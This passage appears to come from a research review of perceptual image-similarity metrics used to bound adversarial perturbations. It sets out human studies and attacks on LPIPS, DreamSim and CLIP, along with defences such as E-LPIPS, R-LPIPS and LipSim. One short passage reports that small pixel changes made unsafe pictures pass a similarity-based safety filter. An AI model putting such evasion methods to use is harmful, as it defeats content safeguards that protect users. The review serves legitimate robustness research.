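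Participants saw each image for one second and had to remember the first, so someone comparing the two at leisure would probably notice more. A person checking images for tampering may have more time but no original to compare them with.

### Searching a ball for visible changes

Sharif and colleagues had earlier searched within pixel-norm limits for images that would mislead people, which this study did not do. Their 399 participants each sorted 25 small images into ten classes. Some saw unaltered images, some saw ordinary adversarial examples, and others saw images altered by a similar amount to mislead both people and the classifier. The table gives the participants' average accuracy.

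| Images and approximate size of change | Unaltered | Ordinary attack | Built to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, 4–5% of pixels changed | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, L2 distance of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, L-infinity distance of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

One of the researchers edited the misleading digits by hand, while a program made the misleading photographs. The limits for the photographs were generous, with an L2 limit six times the radius that Laidlaw and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 (6 versus 1) and an L-infinity limit of 0.1, about three times theirs. The results show that a limit can look safe under ordinary attacks and still allow images that people misread, but they do not show that tighter limits allow equally misleading images. Laidlaw and colleagues tested only images from classifier attacks, so their study could not have revealed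 a similar problem with LPIPS.

Sharif and colleagues' experiment also offers some evidence for perceptual metrics. They made the two kinds of altered photograph at an L2 distance of 6 by starting one attack from images with high SSIM and the other from images with low SSIM. People were 89% accurate on the first kind and 57% on the second, so SSIM reflected a difference in accuracy that L2 distance did not.

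But SSIM also gave high scores to some dissimilar images and low scores to some similar ones. Two pictures of different animals had an SSIM of 0.89, where 1 means identical, while a noisy copy of one of them scored only 0.77 against its original. A slightly shifted and rotated picture of a horse scored 0.36, though it still looked much like the original. Sharif and colleagues did not test LPIPS, but they warned that other similarity metrics might fail in the same ways and recommended testing with people as well as with metrics.

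In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, participants pressed an arrow key to strengthen a change to a photograph until they could just notice it. The study used three photographs and ten kinds of change, and kept data from the 42 of 68 participants who passed its attention checks. If a distance measure matched perception, it would place all the just-noticeable versions of a photograph equally far from the original.

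A distance between activations in the last hidden layer of Inception V3, an image classifier, failed this test badly. In a photograph of a macaw, people noticed scattered red dots at a median distance of 1.8, but noticed a gradient-based attack at a median of 13.6. A pixel norm that cubes the differences instead of squaring them fitted best, though imperfectly.

This result is limited evidence against LPIPS, because the attack targeted Inception V3 and so moved that network's last layer by design. LPIPS compares several layers, and in an externally bounded attack it does not depend on the target network. The result is more worrying for self-bounded attacks, where LPIPS may fail in the same way by being too narrow.

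The same study found that people noticed changes around a cat's eyes at a median strength of 37, compared with 62 when the same number of colour values changed at random places. No pixel norm can reflect this effect of location.

L2 distance tracks people's ratings much better when all the attacks are of a similar kind. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) asked 18 people in a laboratory to compare 360 adversarial images with their originals and rate each change on a five-step scale from "imperceptible" to "very annoying". Across individual images, the rank correlation between distance and rating was 0.958 for L2, 0.939 for SSIM and 0.973 for the best metric in the study, but only 0.645 for L-infinity. The study did not include LPIPS.

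Fezza and colleagues' result for L2 does not support their broad conclusion that pixel norms are unsuitable for measuring adversarial changes. Attack strengths ranged from invisible to severe, which makes high correlations easier to reach. All six attacks adjusted pixel values along the classifier's gradient, and none shifted or recoloured the picture. The case for LPIPS over L2 therefore depends on testing other kinds of change, as Laidlaw and colleagues did.

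A visible change may still look natural. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019), workers saw an original and an attacked image side by side for three seconds and picked the more realistic one. They chose the attacked image 47.6% of the time when the attack had changed its colours and 43.3% when it had changed its textures, where 50% would mean they could not tell which was more realistic. A blue car recoloured red could pass this test even though people asked whether the two images were the same would notice the change. A distance limit that rules out the red car is therefore too strict if the attack only needs to avoid suspicion, but correct if it must leave no visible difference.

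### Judging how much an image has changed

In the more recent *UniSlider* study, Serrano-Lozano, Ceylan and colleagues (2026) needed a distance that grows steadily as an image-editing slider moves. They showed 15 people an original image and two edited versions, and asked which edit had changed the image more. The study used 15 scenes, each with one type of edit, such as "make it winter", at four strengths. From 538 choices, the researchers estimated how large each change looked, on a separate scale for each scene.

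TPIPS, a newer metric that takes a text prompt, and DreamSim agreed best with people, with rank correlations of 0.856 and 0.855. LPIPS followed at 0.827 and CLIP at 0.802. All the perceptual metrics did clearly better than raw pixel differences, which had a linear correlation of 0.740. The linear and rank figures are comparable because they differed by no more than 0.01 for any metric, according to Serrano-Lozano and colleagues. The comparison covers only about 60 edited images, at four strengths in each of 15 scenes, so the gap of 0.03 between DreamSim and LPIPS is too small to settle which is better.

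Training on forced-choice rankings does not guarantee that twice the distance looks like twice the change, but in this study the distances rose roughly in line with the estimated size of the change. Each scene had its own scale, however, so the study does not show that the same distance looks equally large in different scenes. The edits were also far more obvious than a typical adversarial change.

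LPIPS did much worse in *CLPIPS* (Trinh, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2026). Twenty people each tried to recreate ten target pictures by writing prompts for an image generator, with ten attempts per picture, and then ranked their attempts by similarity to the target. The rank correlation between LPIPS and their rankings was only 0.432. Generated attempts can differ from the target in content, layout and style at once, whereas an adversarial image usually keeps the original scene, so this low correlation is probably more relevant to very wide LPIPS balls than to narrow ones.

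Adjusting the weights of LPIPS to fit the participants' rankings raised the correlation to 0.524. Trinh and colleagues fitted one set of weights to everyone, so although they call the result a personalised metric, they did not test whether people differ consistently. They suggest that some people may care more about matching colours and others about object shapes. They acknowledge that they did not directly test the new weights on unseen images, so some of the improvement may be overfitting.

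If people do differ in this way, no single LPIPS radius will suit everyone. In BAPPS, two people chose the same patch only about two-thirds of the time. They might have disagreed because of such preferences, or because they guessed when the two patches looked equally close. The published scores are not enough to tell which.

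## Attacks on the metrics themselves

The human studies tested LPIPS on images that researchers had made for other purposes. An attacker can instead search for the images on which LPIPS and people disagree most. Laidlaw and colleagues note that Wang and Simoncelli used constrained searches in 2008 to compare earlier perceptual measures. The search is easy with LPIPS because the distance comes from a neural network, and the gradient methods that fool classifiers work on it too.

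### Images that look different but have a small distance

Kettunen and colleagues tested directly for the too-wide failure. They added slight noise to a photograph a and took the LPIPS distance between the clean and noisy versions as the radius ε of a ball. Inside that ball, they searched for the image x with the smallest L2 distance to an unrelated photograph b:

$$\min_{x}\;\|x-b\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(a,x)\le\epsilon$$

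If LPIPS matched human vision, every image within the noisy version's LPIPS distance of the original would look about as close to the original as the noisy version does. But across 30 photographs, the images that the search found within that distance were on average 16.2 times as far from the original in L2 distance as the noisy version when LPIPS used VGG, and 15.2 times as far when it used SqueezeNet. For example, if the noise typically changed each colour value by 1% of its range, the search could change it by about 16% without exceeding that LPIPS distance.

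Kettunen and colleagues' search moves the image towards a different picture. They describe the results as wildly different from the originals, but did not ask other people to judge. A large L2 distance alone would not prove that LPIPS failed, since a slightly shifted image is also far from its original in L2. The attack targeted the version of LPIPS with learned weights. This version ignores any channel with a weight of zero, so the unweighted distance that Laidlaw and colleagues use may miss fewer changes.

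LPIPS can also go wrong when the search has no unrelated target. Kettunen and colleagues took ten nearly identical versions of an image, differing only in random noise or small shifts, and searched for the image with the smallest total squared LPIPS distance to all ten. The resulting image looked less like the ten versions than their plain pixel average did, even though averaging removes the noise and blurs the shifted copies.

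Newer metrics fail in the same way. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) changed a plain grey image to bring its CLIP embedding as close as possible to that of a photograph. The result was visual noise that had a similar embedding to the photograph but looked nothing like it.

Another attack targeted a filter that detects unsafe pictures by comparing each new picture with known examples. L-infinity changes of at most 8/255 made unsafe pictures match safe ones. With CLIP or DreamSim as the distance, the filter's accuracy fell from over 90% to under 40%, although the altered pictures were still visibly unsafe.

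*BiRQA* (Gushchin, Vatolin and Antsiferova, 2026) describes attacks that make damaged images score as closer to their originals. Before the attack, LPIPS scores had a rank correlation of 0.893 with the human quality ratings in KADID-10k, a collection of 10,125 distorted versions of 81 photographs. AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, reduced the correlation to 0.239 with changes of at most 8/255. For TOPIQ, a newer metric that fits the ratings better, the correlation fell from 0.938 to 0.269.

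However, a rank correlation depends only on the order of the images. It would have stayed the same if the attack had reduced every distance by the same amount. The figures therefore show that the scores became unreliable, but not how many badly damaged images would fall inside an LPIPS ball of a given radius.

### Images that look alike but have a large distance

Kettunen and colleagues also ran the opposite search, which keeps the L2 change small and makes the LPIPS distance as large as possible:

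$$\max_{x}\;d(a,x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|x-a\|_2^2\le\epsilon$$

With VGG, the squared LPIPS distance between the altered image and its original was 3.12 times the average between two different photographs in the dataset. With SqueezeNet, it was 1.74 times the average. On the unsquared scale that Laidlaw and colleagues use, the ratios would be roughly 1.8 and 1.3, so the distance for a barely visible change would still be larger than the typical distance between unrelated photographs. Kettunen and colleagues used the small L2 limit in place of human judgments, and report that the altered images look very similar to the originals.

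To see why both attacks succeed, they examined how LPIPS grows for very small changes v to an image x₀. The distance is zero at x₀ and can't be negative, so it starts out flat and then curves upwards:

$$d(x_0,x_0+v)\approx\tfrac12\,v^{\top}Hv$$

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Each eigenvector is a pattern of pixel changes, and its eigenvalue measures how sensitive LPIPS is to that pattern. The mean eigenvalue measures the average sensitivity of LPIPS to random noise.

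On ten images 400 pixels wide, the largest eigenvalue was on average 4,540 times the mean eigenvalue. Kettunen and colleagues could compute the smallest only on images 64 pixels wide, where it was about 5.5 millionths of the mean. This LPIPS distance grows with the square of the change's size. To reach the same distance as random noise, a change in the most sensitive direction therefore needs to be only 1/67 as large as the noise, while a change in the least sensitive direction can be more than 400 times as large. At 64 pixels, the condition number, which is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, is about 112 million.

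LPIPS barely reacts to changes in many directions. When the eigenvalues are scaled to have a mean of 1, their variance is 422, the same as if one direction in 423 had all the sensitivity and the others had none.

Kettunen and colleagues trace some of these gaps to max pooling, which passes on only the largest activation in each small region of the network's input to that step. An attacker can alter the smaller activations without affecting later layers, as long as they stay below the largest. But the eigenvalues describe only tiny changes, so they do not predict how far a full attack can go. The search inside the noise ball reached about 16 times the size of the noise, far short of 400.

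In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) ran a similar attack on the ImageNet-100 validation images, with an L-infinity limit of 0.05. Nearly all the altered images had an LPIPS distance above 0.5 from their originals. They treat 0.5 as the distance beyond which people can see a difference, a threshold they credit to Laidlaw and colleagues.

The threshold in *R-LPIPS* cannot be compared with Laidlaw and colleagues' threshold because the two papers define LPIPS differently. The formula in *R-LPIPS* squares the distance and includes the learned weights, while Laidlaw and colleagues' formula does neither. Squaring alone would make the result stronger, but the weights could make it stronger or weaker.

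Laidlaw and colleagues did not find that changes become visible at a distance of 0.5 either. When they limited their attacks to that distance, participants called 9% of the PPGD pairs and 27% of the LPA pairs different. At a limit of 1, they called 25% and 45% different.

The changes to the images in *R-LPIPS* may also be more visible than the paper assumes. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.05 is about 13/255. Participants in Laidlaw and colleagues' study called 39% of image pairs different after an L-infinity attack on a classifier with a limit of only 8/255. Some of the large LPIPS distances may therefore be correct, which would make this experiment weaker evidence that LPIPS limits are too narrow.

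The evidence against DreamSim is clearer because the changes were much smaller. In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) altered 500 ImageNet pictures, each by an L2 distance of at most 1. In a picture 224 pixels wide, a distance of 1 is a typical change of about 0.7/255 per colour value. The mean DreamSim distance between the original and altered pictures was about 0.6, which DreamSim also gives to pairs of plainly different pictures.

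Attacking the reference images in NIGHTS, the dataset of image triplets used to train DreamSim, reduced DreamSim's agreement with people from 96.2% to 46.3% with an L2 change of 0.5, and to 0.9% with a change of 2. Two of the three networks that DreamSim combines did better alone. With a change of 0.5, DINO agreed with people 81.9% of the time and OpenCLIP 72.3%, so combining networks does not by itself make a metric harder to attack.

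### Flipping a ranking

*Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (Ghildyal and Liu, 2023) compared many metrics on the same task. Ghildyal and Liu took 12,227 triplets of 64 by 64 pixel images from BAPPS on which all five people had chosen the same patch as closer to the reference. They altered the patch that the metric ranked as closer until the metric ranked it as further away than the other one. They checked by eye that the changes were imperceptible, so people's choice should stay the same and a flipped ranking counts as an error by the metric.

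One of their attacks was projected gradient descent (PGD), which could change each colour value by at most about 4/255. Another changed a single pixel and needed only the metric's scores, without access to its network. They also ran PGD on larger images from PieAPP and from CLIC, an image-compression challenge. From PieAPP, they kept only triplets on which more than 85% of people agreed. The table shows how often the attacks flipped rankings that had matched people's choices. DISTS is a learned metric that compares structure and texture across the whole image instead of position by position.

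| Metric | Correct before attack (BAPPS) | Flipped by PGD (BAPPS) | Flipped by one pixel (BAPPS) | Flipped by PGD (PieAPP, 256 pixels) | Flipped by PGD (CLIC, 768 pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 79.7% | 24% | 43% | 6% | 80% |
| SSIM | 80.8% | 54% | 18% | 37% | 98% |
| LPIPS, AlexNet | 92.4% | 78% | 82% | 73% | 99.7% |
| LPIPS, VGG | 89.8% | 88% | 66% | not reported | not reported |
| DISTS | 91.3% | 21% | 67% | 4% | 33% |

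L2 distance reacts equally to all directions of change, so the flips in its row occur because the two distorted images were almost equally far from the reference to begin with, not because L2 has hidden weaknesses. Such near-ties seem to be common in CLIC, where PGD flipped 80% of L2's rankings, so the near-total failure of LPIPS there is weaker evidence of vulnerability than it appears. The PieAPP result is stronger evidence, because PGD flipped only 6% of L2's rankings but 73% of those from LPIPS with AlexNet.

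On BAPPS, a PGD attack takes LPIPS with AlexNet from the most accurate metric in the table to one of the least accurate. Its accuracy falls from 92.4% to about 20% when the attacker leaves alone the triplets that the metric already gets wrong. Under the same attack, L2 falls to about 61% and DISTS to 72%. DISTS also uses a neural network, so learned metrics do not always fail this test. It may do better because it replaces max pooling with a smoother operation and compares the whole image at once. The test does not show whether a limit based on DISTS would allow visible changes, and it might well do so if the metric mainly compares overall texture.

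The one-pixel result probably depends on the patches being small. On a patch 64 pixels wide, the last three layers of AlexNet have only 3 by 3 positions each, and every position depends on most of the patch, so one pixel can affect the entire grid. On a larger image, it would affect a much smaller share of the positions.

In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari and colleagues also attacked LPIPS on BAPPS. They used a larger limit of 8/255, but LPIPS's agreement with people fell by at most about 15 percentage points. Their attack was probably weaker than Ghildyal and Liu's. The difference is not explained by their including triplets on which people disagreed, because agreement should still have fallen below 50% if most rankings had flipped, and it never did.

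All these flips push the better patch away from the reference, so they test for the too-narrow failure. Ghildyal and Liu also reversed the attack on LPIPS with AlexNet, pulling the worse patch towards the reference, and flipped 60% of the rankings. After such a flip, any LPIPS ball around the reference that contains the better patch also contains the worse one. This only partly tests for the too-wide failure, because the worse patch may still be far from the reference.

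Ghildyal and Liu then tested whether changes that flip one metric's rankings also flip those of other metrics. They flipped rankings by LPIPS with AlexNet by moving pixels slightly, and kept 2,726 cases in which they could not see the change. These images flipped only 4% of the correct rankings from L2 and 6% each for DISTS and LPIPS with VGG, but 31% for PIM, a metric trained on video frames to tolerate small shifts. Adding 20 steps of PGD against LPIPS with AlexNet raised the figures to 12% for L2, 33% for DISTS, 43% for LPIPS with VGG and 39% for PIM. On the larger PieAPP images, PGD alone flipped only 11% of the rankings from LPIPS with VGG and under 10% for every other metric.

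Much of the weakness is therefore specific to the backbone, so requiring a small distance on several metrics would exclude many images that fool only one. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) uses nine quality measures, including LPIPS and DISTS, to judge how visible its attacks are, because single measures can disagree on adversarial images and are themselves open to attack. But an attacker who knows all the metrics can optimise against them together, much as the DreamSim attack did with three networks.

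### Consequences for an LPIPS ball

Most of these experiments test for the too-narrow failure, probably because it is easier to demonstrate. Researchers can make a pixel change small enough to be hard to see, whereas showing that two images at a small distance look different requires human judgment. When the metric is used to limit attacks, the less-tested failure may be more serious. An attacker confined to an LPIPS ball gains nothing from directions in which LPIPS overstates changes, but can make large changes in directions where LPIPS barely increases.

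The exaggerated directions still matter because a real attacker does not have to respect an LPIPS limit. On CIFAR-10, Laidlaw and colleagues found that images from their L2, L-infinity, spatial and recolouring test attacks had an average AlexNet distance of 1.13, more than twice the limit of 0.5 for PPGD and LPA. A classifier that withstood every attack within that limit could therefore still fail against many ordinary attacks.

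When the ball is wide enough to include visible changes, how visible an attack is depends on how it searches the ball as well as on the radius. With the same limit of 0.5, people noticed LPA's changes three times as often as PPGD's. They still missed most of LPA's changes, so attacks on classifiers have not produced anything as extreme as the images that Kettunen and colleagues found. One likely reason is that attacks can exploit the mistakes current classifiers make on images that still look much like the original.

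A more robust classifier would make fewer such mistakes, so an attack on it would have to move towards images that really resemble another class, as Kettunen and colleagues' search did. It could reach one only if the usual distance limit allows images that people would label differently. Sharif and colleagues tested this for pixel norms by asking people to classify the altered images, but none of these attacks on LPIPS included such a test.

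## Metrics built to resist attack, and whether they give better perturbation sets

The attacks on LPIPS and DreamSim led several groups to build metrics that are harder to fool. Most of these metrics prevent small pixel changes from producing large distances, which would make a perturbation set too narrow by excluding images that have barely changed. It is at least as important to keep the set from being so wide that it includes images that have changed too much.

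Making a metric resist attack can conflict with making it a good limit on image changes, because a metric can become harder to attack just by reacting less to everything. A metric that assigned zero distance to every pair of images would never change under attack, but its ball around any image would contain every possible image. Resistance to attack is therefore weak evidence that a metric is useful as a limit, unless visible changes still produce large distances.

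### Averaging over transformed copies

E-LPIPS, which Kettunen and colleagues proposed alongside their attacks on LPIPS, applies the same random transformation T to both images and averages the LPIPS distance over many such transformations:

$$d_{\text{E-LPIPS}}(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_T\left[d_{\text{LPIPS}}(T(x),T(y))\right]$$

Each transformation combines a shift of up to seven pixels, flips, a swap of the horizontal and vertical axes, shuffling of the colour channels, random dimming of each channel and a reduction in size. A change that depends on the exact alignment of the pixels with the network's filters tends to stop working when the images move or shrink. Because both images undergo the same transformation, E-LPIPS is still sensitive to a shift of one image relative to the other.

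Kettunen and colleagues also altered the VGG backbone. They replaced max pooling with average pooling and used dropout to switch off a random 1% of the activations in each evaluation. They compared all the convolutional layers instead of a selection, as well as the input's colour values, which amounts to adding an L2 distance with a learned weight.

They then repeated their search for a very different image that was no farther from the original, as measured by the metric, than the noisy copy was. The table shows how far the search got as they added each part of the defence.

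| Version of the metric | L2 distance reached, as a multiple of the noise |
|---|---|
| LPIPS with VGG | 16.3 |
| With all layers and average pooling | 14.5 |
| With shifts, rotations and axis swaps | 10.8 |
| With colour changes | 6.3 |
| With several scales | 4.6 |
| With dropout (full E-LPIPS) | 3.0 |

This is direct evidence that E-LPIPS has a smaller too-wide failure. Most of the improvement came from its random transformations and dropout. E-LPIPS also contains an L2 term, which could favor it because the experiment measures success in L2, but the step that introduced this term only reduced the figure from 16.3 to 14.5.

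The attacker had full knowledge of the defence and optimised over the random transformations. Similar defences have failed to protect classifiers against such attacks. Kettunen and colleagues suggest that a metric is harder to fool than a classifier because the attacker must control all the features the metric compares, not only a final output, but they do not claim a guarantee.

The opposite attack, which seeks the largest distance for a small L2 change, reached 0.63 times the average distance between different photographs with E-LPIPS, down from 3.12 times with LPIPS. The sensitivity of E-LPIPS also varies less with the direction of the change. A tiny change in the least sensitive direction could be about 11 times as large as random noise at the same distance, compared with more than 400 times for LPIPS. The 11-fold figure comes from a weakened version of E-LPIPS on small images, so the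 full version may do better.

E-LPIPS agrees with human judgements about as well as LPIPS does. It scored 69.16% on the forced-choice test, between the VGG and SqueezeNet versions of LPIPS. Computing it precisely takes longer, because Kettunen and colleagues recommend averaging at least 300 evaluations. One random evaluation per step is usually enough for optimisation, so an attacker could use single evaluations during the search and compute the full average only to check that the final image is inside the ball.

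### Training a metric on attacked images

R-LPIPS applies adversarial training to the metric. Ghazanfari and colleagues leave AlexNet unchanged and retrain only the channel weights w on the BAPPS triplets, along with a small network g that converts two distances into a predicted human choice. At each step, an attack alters one of the two distorted patches to make the prediction as wrong as possible:

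$$\min_{\theta,w}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\ell\left[g_\theta\big(d_w(x,x_0+\delta),\,d_w(x,x_1)\big),\,h\right]$$

Here x is the reference patch, x₀ and x₁ are its distorted versions, θ are the parameters of g, h records what people chose, and ℓ is the prediction loss. Training can reduce the weight of channels that are easy to manipulate, but it cannot change how any channel responds to an image.

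The gain was modest in Ghazanfari and colleagues' own tests. Under an L-infinity attack of 8/255, average agreement with people across the six types of distortion in BAPPS was 62.4% for R-LPIPS and 59.9% for LPIPS. Without an attack, R-LPIPS had slightly lower agreement than LPIPS, at 69.2% compared with 69.8%. Gushchin and colleagues retrained R-LPIPS and tested it with AutoAttack at the same limit. Agreement was 29.8% for R-LPIPS and 13.5% for LPIPS.

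BiRQA, a metric by Gushchin and colleagues, feeds four hand-designed maps of the differences and detail in an image pair into a small network, which predicts the quality rating people would give the distorted image. Adversarial training is awkward for such a metric because an attack may make the image look slightly worse, and then the original rating is no longer quite right.

Anchored adversarial training doesn't need new ratings for attacked images. It leaves half of each batch of 16 images unaltered as anchors and attacks the rest. The training applies a penalty if an attacked image's predicted score rises above that of the nearest anchor with a higher human rating, or falls below that of the nearest anchor with a lower one.

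Under AutoAttack, this training raised BiRQA's agreement with people on BAPPS from 37.6% to 58.0%. It also raised LPIPS's agreement to 45.9%, well above that of R-LPIPS. Much of the benefit therefore comes from the training method rather than BiRQA's design. On the KADID-10k quality ratings, BiRQA's rank correlation under AutoAttack rose from 0.350 to 0.597, while its correlation on unattacked images fell only from 0.954 to 0.941.

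Gushchin and colleagues also prove a bound on the largest error E in a batch:

$$E\le\varepsilon+\eta+R\,\delta$$

In this formula, ε is the largest error on an anchor, η is the largest gap between an image's rating and those of its nearest anchors, R is the range of ratings in the batch, and δ is the largest ranking violation as a fraction of that range. With ratings from 0 to 10, the paper's example gives a maximum error of 0.45. But δ comes from the attacked images, so the bound applies only to attacks already run and does not certify the score of a new image against a stronger attack.

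BiRQA may have one advantage as an attack limit. Using the same radius for every image requires a common scale, and quality ratings place distortions of different images on one. However, Gushchin and colleagues tested BiRQA only as a measure of quality, and how bad an image looks is not quite the same as whether people notice a change.

### Guaranteeing that the distance grows slowly

LipSim comes with a mathematical guarantee. Ghazanfari and colleagues use a network f that is 1-Lipschitz, which means that its output never changes by more than its input:

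$$\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2\le\|\delta\|_2$$

They build the network from layers that each satisfy this condition, train it on ImageNet to reproduce DreamSim's embeddings (distillation), and then fine-tune it on the human choices in NIGHTS. The network's final step gives each embedding a length of 1. Like DreamSim, LipSim uses the cosine distance between embeddings.

For vectors of length 1, the cosine distance is half the squared L2 distance, so the Lipschitz condition gives

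$$d(x,x+\delta)=\tfrac12\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2^2\le\tfrac12\|\delta\|_2^2$$

An L2 change of 1 can therefore produce a LipSim distance of at most 0.5, however the attacker chooses it. When Ghazanfari and colleagues ran attacks of that size, LipSim distances were close to zero, while DreamSim distances averaged about 0.6.

The same condition can certify a ranking. Suppose that LipSim places x₁ closer to the reference x than x₀, by a margin M = d(x,x₀) − d(x,x₁). A change δ to the reference can reduce this margin by at most ‖δ‖₂ times the distance between the embeddings of x₀ and x₁. The ranking therefore cannot flip as long as

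$$\|\delta\|_2<\frac{M}{\|f(x_0)-f(x_1)\|_2}$$

The guarantee lowers accuracy. The version of LipSim with the best certified score at the smallest radius agreed with people on 82.9% of NIGHTS triplets, compared with 96.2% for DreamSim. It was certifiably correct on 66.4% of triplets for L2 changes up to 36/255, and on 23.5% for those up to 108/255. In a picture 224 pixels wide, the larger limit corresponds to a typical change of only about 0.3/255 per colour value. Actual attacks lowered scores less than the certificates allow for. With an L2 limit of 2, a version that scored 85.6% without an attack still scored 72.2%, while DreamSim's score fell to 0.9%.

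An attack limit set with LipSim always includes small pixel changes, because by the inequality above, every LipSim ball of radius r contains the whole L2 ball of radius √(2r). A classifier that withstands every change in the LipSim ball therefore also withstands every change in that L2 ball. But the guarantee does not keep the LipSim ball from being too wide. A network that gave every image the same embedding would also satisfy the Lipschitz condition, so the proof does not rule out a LipSim ball that contains a completely different picture.

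### Features from robust networks

Croce and colleagues make the underlying network robust before using it as a metric. Their main method, FARE, fine-tunes CLIP or DINO on ImageNet pictures without labels. An attack on each picture x moves its embedding as far as possible from the one that the original network φ₀ gives the unaltered picture, and training then pulls it back:

$$\min_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le4/255}\|\phi_0(x)-\phi(x+\delta)\|_2^2\right]$$

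A second method, TeCoA, trains CLIP to match attacked pictures with the names of their classes. Neither method uses human judgments of similarity. The table gives the share of human choices that each metric predicts, before and after an L-infinity attack of 4/255.

| Metric | NIGHTS, no attack | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS, no attack | BAPPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 90.2% | 1.1% | 71.5% | 0.1% |
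| Robust DINO (FARE) | 90.9% | 72.2% | 74.4% | 23.7% |
| CLIP | 87.2% | 0.0% | 68.2% | 0.0% |
| Robust CLIP (TeCoA) | 92.3% | 81.9% | 74.1% | 26.8% |
| Robust CLIP (TeCoA), fine-tuned on NIGHTS | 95.0% | 87.2% | 74.7% | 29.2% |
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 72.8% | 7.0% |
| LipSim, most robust version | 85.1% | 32.8% | 73.1% | 7.0% |

R-LPIPS and LipSim have identical BAPPS scores under attack, and they also match under L2 attacks, so one of the two rows may contain a copying error.

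The robust networks predict human choices better than the originals even without an attack. This is unusual, because adversarial training normally reduces accuracy on unaltered images. Croce and colleagues suggest that adversarial training suppresses meaningless features and makes the networks rely more on shape, as people do.

Robustness is far lower on BAPPS than on NIGHTS. Near-ties in BAPPS probably do not explain the whole difference, because L2 distance still ranked about 61% of triplets correctly under Ghildyal and Liu's attack of the same size. However, their choice of triplets made the test easier.

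The BAPPS result is also more relevant to attack limits. BAPPS uses blur, noise and small warps, which are closer to an attacker's changes than the differences in pose, colour, and the number and shape of objects that NIGHTS covers. The metrics have therefore gained least on the kind of change that matters most for an attack limit.

Croce and colleagues did find signs that the too-wide failure is smaller for robust CLIP. When they started from a grey image and changed it to match a photograph's embedding, robust CLIP produced a recognisable version of the photograph instead of noise. In the test with the filter for unsafe pictures, the attack reduced robust CLIP's accuracy only from 92.2% to 75.0%.

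However, some of the reconstructed images were mirrored or slightly shifted. Mirroring a photo of a dog doesn't change its label, so a ball that includes the mirrored image may be suitable if the limit is meant to preserve labels, but not if it is meant to keep changes invisible. The reconstruction test also looks for the best match to a photograph, not the most different image within a fixed distance. The second search is harder, and E-LPIPS is the only metric built to resist attack that has been tested with it.

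### Attacks limited by R-LPIPS

Ghazanfari and colleagues ran the one direct test of a robust metric as an attack limit. They used PPGD and LPA to attack two CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with PAT, first with an LPIPS limit of 0.5 and then with an R-LPIPS limit of 0.5. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy under attack.

| Classifier | PPGD, LPIPS limit | PPGD, R-LPIPS limit | LPA, LPIPS limit | LPA, R-LPIPS limit |
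|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAT, limit from AlexNet | 26.6% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 0.2% |
| PAT, limit from the classifier itself | 13.1% | 3.1% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

Ghazanfari and colleagues conclude that R-LPIPS leads to stronger attacks. But the comparison is only fair if a distance limit of 0.5 allows equally visible changes under both metrics, and their results suggest it does not.

In an attack on the ImageNet-100 images with L-infinity changes of up to about 13/255, LPIPS exceeded 0.5, but R-LPIPS stayed far below it, even when the search targeted R-LPIPS itself. An R-LPIPS ball of radius 0.5 therefore seems to contain every such change.

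Some of those changes are easy to see. In Laidlaw and colleagues' study, people noticed L-infinity changes of only 8/255 more often than the changes LPA made under an LPIPS limit of 0.5. At the same numerical limit, R-LPIPS therefore allows changes that are easier to notice.

If the same holds on CIFAR-10, much of the drop in accuracy is to be expected. The classifier trained with the AlexNet limit is only 28.7% accurate against L-infinity attacks of 8/255, so a strong attack that could use changes up to 13/255 would reduce its accuracy considerably further.

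Training a metric on rankings does not determine its scale, because the small network that converts distances into choices can adapt if all distances halve. For example, suppose every channel weight in R-LPIPS were 0.5. A limit of 0.5 would then allow an unweighted LPIPS distance of 1, or about 1.41 if the limit applied to the squared distance.

No human study has matched the two limits. Ghazanfari and colleagues show example images and call the changes invisible, but they did not test this with participants. Even for plain LPIPS, the human evidence about a limit of 0.5 comes from ImageNet-100, while Ghazanfari and colleagues attacked the much smaller images of CIFAR-10.

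A fairer test would adjust the R-LPIPS limit until people noticed its attacks as often as they noticed LPIPS-limited attacks, and then compare accuracy. Laidlaw and colleagues matched the strengths of their seven types of attack in this way.

R-LPIPS may still have exposed a real weakness in PAT. PAT never trains on harmless changes whose distance LPIPS exaggerates, and an R-LPIPS ball could include them. The experiment cannot separate the effect of a better-shaped perturbation set from the effect of a larger one.

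### Robust metrics in training

Ghazanfari and colleagues proposed R-PAT, which would train classifiers on attacks limited by R-LPIPS, but left it to future work. No published study appears to have trained classifiers this way with R-LPIPS, E-LPIPS or LipSim, and probably none has with the robust CLIP and DINO metrics or BiRQA.

The closest recent use is in explaining classifiers. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) measures distance with activations from five stages of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. It uses this distance to find counterfactuals, which are altered images that change a classifier's answer and so help explain it. The search resembles an attack, but it is meant for explanation, not training.

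Another option is to define the limit without a neural network, which leaves no network for an attacker to exploit. Muthukumar and colleagues adapted AutoAttack to their Projected Displacement measure and used it to evaluate published robust classifiers. Unlike an LPIPS ball, the set of changes this measure allows is convex, which makes it easier to bring an image back inside. However, the measure can still class the replacement of a small object as safe.

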